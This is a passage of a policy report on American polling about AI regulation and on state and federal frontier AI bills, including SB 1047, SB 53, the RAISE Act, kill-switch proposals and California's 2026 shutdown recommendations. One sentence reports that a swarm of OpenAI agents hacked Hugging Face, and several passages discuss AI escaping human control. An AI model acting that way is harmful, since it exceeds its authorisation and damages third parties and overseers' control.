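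Of the four, banking is the closest to AI training, because banks change constantly and their assets measure risk only indirectly. But a bank's size indicates roughly how much others would lose if it failed. Training compute doesn't indicate how much damage a model would cause, because that depends on what the model can do and who is using it.

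## What voters and legislators have supported

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want stricter rules for AI, and most polls find majorities in both parties. Pollsters rarely ask whether the government should be able to refuse permission for a model, as it could under a licensing law. State legislatures have passed frontier AI laws by wide margins, but none of the licensing proposals described earlier has reached a floor vote.

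### Regulation in general

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of American adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In the same poll, 81% put safety before innovation.

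The interviews took place after a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July and after Dario Amodei of Anthropic in September called for a slowdown. Those events may have raised support for regulation, but they don't explain all of it. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had hardly changed since Quinnipiac's poll in March.

Other pollsters found majority support for regulation before the summer. In February and March 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens, and 65%, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported that 68% wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety.

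The parties may have moved apart during 2026. In March, a Vanderbilt University poll found that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. An October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found a much wider gap, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Among all adults in that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow.

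President Trump may have caused some of this change. In September he called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", and Republican voters may have followed him. But the pollsters asked different questions of different samples, so the trend is uncertain.

People agree less on who should regulate AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach but had little agreement about who should be in charge. In research by the Harris Poll and HarrisX for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, though, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost, *Poll*, 2026). About four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the issue, which may partly explain the appeal of an agency that both parties control.

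They trust the companies even less. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43% thought industry-drafted regulations were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Anthropic's draft federal bill therefore starts at a disadvantage with the public, whatever it contains.

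### Support for a licence

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that campaigns for slower AI development, asked one of the few poll questions about something like a licence. In January 2025, 73% of its 1,228 respondents supported requiring both safety measures and a government board's approval before a company could deploy an advanced model. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 74% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans were in favour.

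That would be a licence to release. But the question combined two policies, safety standards and an approval board, and the only alternative it offered was to regulate users instead of developers. Respondents who wanted safety standards without an approval board could not say so, and the 73% may include many of them.

In a July 2026 Verasight survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment. In a separate question, 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky system.

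The table compares these results with other questions about rules before release.

| Poll | Date and sample | Policy in the question | Support | Opposed, or chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, in Transformer | January 2025, 1,228 people | Safety measures and approval by a government board | 73% | 7% |
| Demand Progress | October 2025, 2,000 adults | Companies must prove systems safe before release | 76% | 12% |
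| AIPI | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Formal review, like that for new drugs, instead of a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| AIPI | June 2026, same sample | Required instead of voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| Verasight | July 2026, 1,690 adults | Federal authority to block a risky system | 80% | Not given |

The second row comes from *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), by the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, and the two June results come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Demand Progress asked about making a company prove its system safe, but not about who would judge the proof. The requirement resembles a licence because the company carries the burden of proof. If the company also judged the proof, though, the rule would be close to the safety frameworks that California already requires.

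All of these questions concern release. Support for controls on building a model is harder to interpret. In AIPI's June poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. But when Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, only 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who accept a pause in a yes-or-no question probably prefer something milder when it is offered.

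None of these questions mentions training compute. The closest is from a University of Maryland survey described by Lewitus and Thomas, in which voters favoured an international agency to regulate "large-scale AI projects". That suggests people accept a rule for big developers in principle, but legislators can't use it to decide whether the rule should start at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Few respondents could have an informed view on that, though they can more sensibly say how much delay they would accept and whom they would trust to decide.

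### How wording changes the answers

AIPI's June report is useful despite the group's views, because AIPI asked the same people about federal oversight in eight ways. Support was lowest, at 59%, when the question was about testing models for national-security risks, and highest, at 78%, when people had to choose between compulsory standards and no regulation. A majority supported oversight each time, but campaigners for and against it could quote figures 19 points apart from the same survey.

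The party split also depended on the wording. On the question that compared AI review with drug approval, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans chose formal review, according to 720 The Voice's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026). When AIPI asked whether people supported a formal review before release, the figures were 64% and 66%. The first question also offered a light-touch alternative, so the mention of drugs may not be the only cause of the difference. About 339 Republicans took part, which gives a margin of error of at least five points, so the two-point Republican lead on the second question means little. The 12-point change among Democrats is less likely to be due to chance.

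Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. When asked to choose between a ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory standards, only 21% did. Most of those who chose the ban in the first question apparently wanted some control over AI, and the ban was the only kind offered. In January 2025, 48% had chosen a ban over no regulation, which suggests that support for a ban grew over the next 17 months. However, AIPI described the earlier sample as Americans and the later one as likely voters.

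Polls can show more support when they ask people whether they agree with a statement than when they ask them to choose between two policies, because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, particularly on subjects they have not thought about much. In June, 86% of respondents agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and every statement about human control got at least 82% agreement. When AIPI asked people to choose between two policies on federal oversight, support ranged from 62% to 78%.

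Sponsors also matter, because they choose which questions to ask and which results to promote, but in these examples the wording seems to have made more difference. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes AIPI as a group that advocates "a more cautious path". AIPI's figures for safety standards were lower than the highest figure, which came from Quinnipiac, a university with no campaign on the issue. The Vanderbilt poll, also from a university, produced some of the lowest figures, but it asked about regulating AI in general, whereas Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards.

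AIPI also recruited its June sample from online panels that anyone can join, then adjusted the results to match the population. Such panels can miss people who would never sign up. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) used a panel based on random selection, so its 65% figure is better evidence of what the whole population thinks, though only about regulation in general.

Hearing arguments against AI regulation does not seem to reverse public support for it. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation harms innovation, but majorities in both parties still supported five proposals then before Congress.

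International rules have much weaker support. In AIPI's June poll, 55% supported coordinating standards with allies and 26% opposed it. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports a May Fox News poll in which voters split 51% to 49% between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination and six in ten Republicans wanted independence. The treaty proposals described earlier would have to overcome that division, which domestic safety rules mostly don't face.

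### How much voters care

Legislators take little risk in ignoring a popular policy if voters don't care much about it. AI ranked last among 13 issues that people said they cared about in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, according to Semafor's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). A new group founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI regulation, sponsored the poll, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

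Quinnipiac's poll that month seems to point the other way. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that about seven in ten voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails. But the question covered only AI, and voters who prefer one candidate's stricter AI policy can still choose the other because of taxes or health care.

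Data centres probably matter more to voters than training thresholds do, because people notice a higher electricity bill much sooner than a missing safety framework. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March, and many candidates campaigned against AI expansion in the midterms. A candidate who won by opposing data centres would have little evidence that constituents want frontier training to be licensed.

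### Ballot initiatives and elections

Californians never voted on the AI Safety Commission initiative, which would have let the state limit what AI systems could do. Its proposer needed 546,651 valid signatures to put it on the November 2026 ballot but withdrew it early in the collection period. One person can file an initiative in California, so the filing and withdrawal are weak evidence of public opinion.

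Two candidates for Congress had written frontier AI laws. One of them, Bores, sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, then ran unsuccessfully for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named him its first target. The group had launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments for races across the country. Anthropic later gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

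Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving. Pelosi had publicly opposed SB 1047. Wiener's state district is home to the most prominent AI companies, so writing the country's strictest frontier AI bill evidently did not make him unelectable among people who live near those companies or work for them.

The two results are weak evidence of voters' views on AI policy. Both districts are heavily Democratic, and both candidates had long records on other subjects. Bores faced a crowded primary, where a candidate can lose for many reasons. The industry's spending may still affect other legislators, who can't rule out that the campaign against Bores worked.

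### Votes in the state legislatures

Large majorities passed all four main state frontier AI bills. The table gives the vote in each state's senate, using the final vote for California and the vote on first passage for New York.

| Bill | Senate vote | Share in favour | Strongest requirements in the version senators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, August 2024 | 30 to 9 | 77% | Shutdown capability, outside audits, no release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
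| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 | 58 to 1 | 98% | Safety protocol, no release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | 29 to 8 | 78% | Published safety framework and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315, May 2026 | 52 to 5 | 91% | Published safety framework, incident reports and yearly outside audits |

In the lower houses, California's Assembly passed SB 1047 by about three to one, New York's passed the RAISE Act by more than five to one, and the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously.

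Sponsors made concessions. Before the final votes on SB 1047, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for false statements to it, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban on risky releases and its shutdown requirement. Wiener also removed outside audits, which would have started in 2030, from an earlier draft of SB 53.

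The votes are only weak evidence that these concessions produced the majorities. The California Senate divided almost identically on SB 1047 and on the much weaker SB 53. Democrats held about three-quarters of its seats both times, so party strength may explain the result better than the content of the bills. In New York, all but one of the senators who voted accepted a ban on releasing dangerous models. Illinois kept a yearly audit in its bill and lost only five votes in its senate.

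Governors did more to weaken the laws than the legislatures did. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after both chambers had passed it. Governor Hochul's amendments to the RAISE Act removed the release ban and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A governor has to consider whether companies will move elsewhere and whether the state can carry out the law. A large company can also lobby a governor more easily than two chambers. Some legislators may also vote for a bill because they expect the governor to change it.

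All these votes concern disclosure, audits or conditions on release. The New York bill to license high-risk systems stayed in committee through two legislative sessions. That only weakly suggests little enthusiasm for it, because most bills die in committee without a vote.

### Supporters and opponents

SB 1047 divided the industry. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, with OpenAI arguing that the federal government should handle frontier safety. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it. The investor Y Combinator organised opposition from start-ups, which feared that anyone who built or modified models would face legal risk. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* recounts that critics also expected the bill to damage open-source AI, because a developer that publishes its weights can't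 control or shut down other people's copies.

The start-ups' objection had less force against SB 53, whose heavier duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but some technology trade groups still opposed it and wanted a federal rule instead. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he appointed a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had been a prominent opponent of that bill. Her involvement probably made the group's recommendations, and SB 53, which drew on them, easier for critics to accept.

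Some objections to thresholds come from people who want more regulation. In 2023 Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, noted that OpenAI had asked for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above "a particular threshold". Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* quotes her complaint that this left out everything the company was already selling. The complaint also applied to that year's executive order, though it applies less now that some commercial models have crossed the 10^26 threshold. Many harms, such as discrimination by hiring software, still do not depend on the size of a training run.

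By 2026 the large developers had moved closer to SB 1047's position on outside checks. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI say they will commit to third-party evaluation. The two companies still disagree about legal requirements, as their split over the Massachusetts bill shows. Without a legal requirement, a company that has promised to invite evaluators can change its mind or choose friendlier ones.

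### The Senate and the states' right to legislate

In 2025, congressional Republicans tried to add a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by a vote of 99 to 1. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* notes that state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors had opposed it.

That vote overstates how many senators wanted states to regulate frontier AI. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clear the ban would fail. Much of the opposition concerned state laws that protected children and artists, and no state yet had a frontier safety law. The ban would have blocked many kinds of state law at once, and senators did not vote separately on compute thresholds.

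The public also shows little support for a complete ban on state AI regulation. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let them act until Congress passes a law, and 20% would let them set their own rules regardless. Even among Republicans, only 20% wanted a ban. Half the public therefore seems willing to let a federal law replace state laws, but only once Congress has passed it.

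Democrats in Congress who support preemption may also lose some support from Democratic voters. In a Demand Progress poll of 2,257 likely voters, 61% of Democrats said they would be less inclined to back a Democrat in Congress who supported a bill to block state AI laws, and 15% said more inclined (Common Dreams, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*). Demand Progress campaigns against preemption, and people often exaggerate how much one issue would change their vote.

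### The blocked kill-switch bill

On September 16, 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if one senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down. The company, not the government, would decide when to shut the model down.

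Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Kennedy feared AI able to improve itself could escape human control. He said he wanted to balance innovation and safety. Senator Paul thought Congress should understand the technology before regulating it, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay.

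Paul's example shows why legislators find scale thresholds attractive. A law limited to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would exempt nearly all medical software, although it could still affect products that run on a frontier model. A threshold would not address Paul's other objection, that Congress should not regulate an industry in a single afternoon.

In AIPI's poll three months earlier, 83% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. AIPI did not ask respondents how such a switch would work, who would control it or which products would need one. Paul's example raised the last of these questions.

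A blocked request for unanimous consent doesn't show how a majority would vote, but other evidence suggests that Kennedy's bill would have struggled anyway. *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, quotes Kennedy as saying there was "no appetite in my caucus" for doing anything about AI. The Republican leader, John Thune, saw no urgency. He accused Democrats of making AI a political issue and said they were holding up a bill that had passed the Commerce Committee in 2024.

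A second attempt failed on September 29, when Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act and Cruz objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner expected Congress to be away until after the midterms. On the same day as the objection, President Trump announced a voluntary agreement instead of new federal rules. In it, AI executives promised outside safety assessments and stronger internal controls.

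### Newsom's order of September 18

Newsom cited the lack of federal rules when he returned to some of the ideas he had vetoed in 2024. Earlier in September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and several industry leaders endorsed a slowdown. Newsom was also a likely 2028 presidential candidate, so he had political as well as practical reasons to act.

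Newsom's order directed two state agencies to recommend changes in the law by November 16. They had to consider independent auditors inside frontier laboratories, outside checks on companies' safety documents, a tested shutdown mechanism and broader incident reporting. The order did not require any company to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

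The order also sped up two laws that Newsom had signed that month. SB 813 creates a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to use these organisations or auditors. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the state must publish the application requirements for the organisations by May 1, 2027, and finish the main work on the register by December 1 of that year.

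On September 23 Newsom named four outside advisers, none of whom came from a frontier AI company. They include Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment and regulation. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Hadfield said independent oversight was urgently needed.

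### What the November report recommended

The state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on the day it was due, and Newsom presented the report two days later. Its proposals would make California's disclosure law, SB 53, much stronger. The table compares the proposals with the current law, based on CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

| Subject | California law in December 2026 | Recommendation |
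|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer sets its own | The state sets a minimum |
| Outside testing | Voluntary | Compulsory, by auditors with a state licence |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Dangerous model | The state can't order a shutdown | The state can order an immediate shutdown |
| Using AI to design AI | No limit | The state may set limits, and developers disclose the computing power they use for it |
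| Whistleblowers | Covers employees | Also covers contractors and former employees |

The shutdown power would apply when officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. An order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. The power resembles the emergency power in the federal FRONTIER Act, but that bill would severely limit early court review.

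These proposals would require auditors, but not developers, to hold a licence. California could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or expertise. The report also suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues. Assigning auditors would reduce that pressure, because a company could no longer replace a strict auditor with a friendlier one.

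Independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment is the nearest thing to a licence for developers. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes this testing as a requirement for AI companies. It also describes state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. As with Amodei's plan, the testing requirement would amount to a licence only if a developer had to pass the tests before continuing a training run.

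The recommendation on disclosure would give the state a figure for the computing power a whole company uses to automate research, whereas SB 53 counts the operations used to train one model. That figure could reveal a developer whose individual models stay below 10^26 operations but whose AI systems do much of the work of building the next model. The figure would need its own counting rules, since the same chips can run experiments written by people and by AI on the same day.

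The recommendations are not binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 California report, welcomed progress on independent evaluation but did not endorse the shutdown power. Wiener has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation in Congress after he is sworn in.
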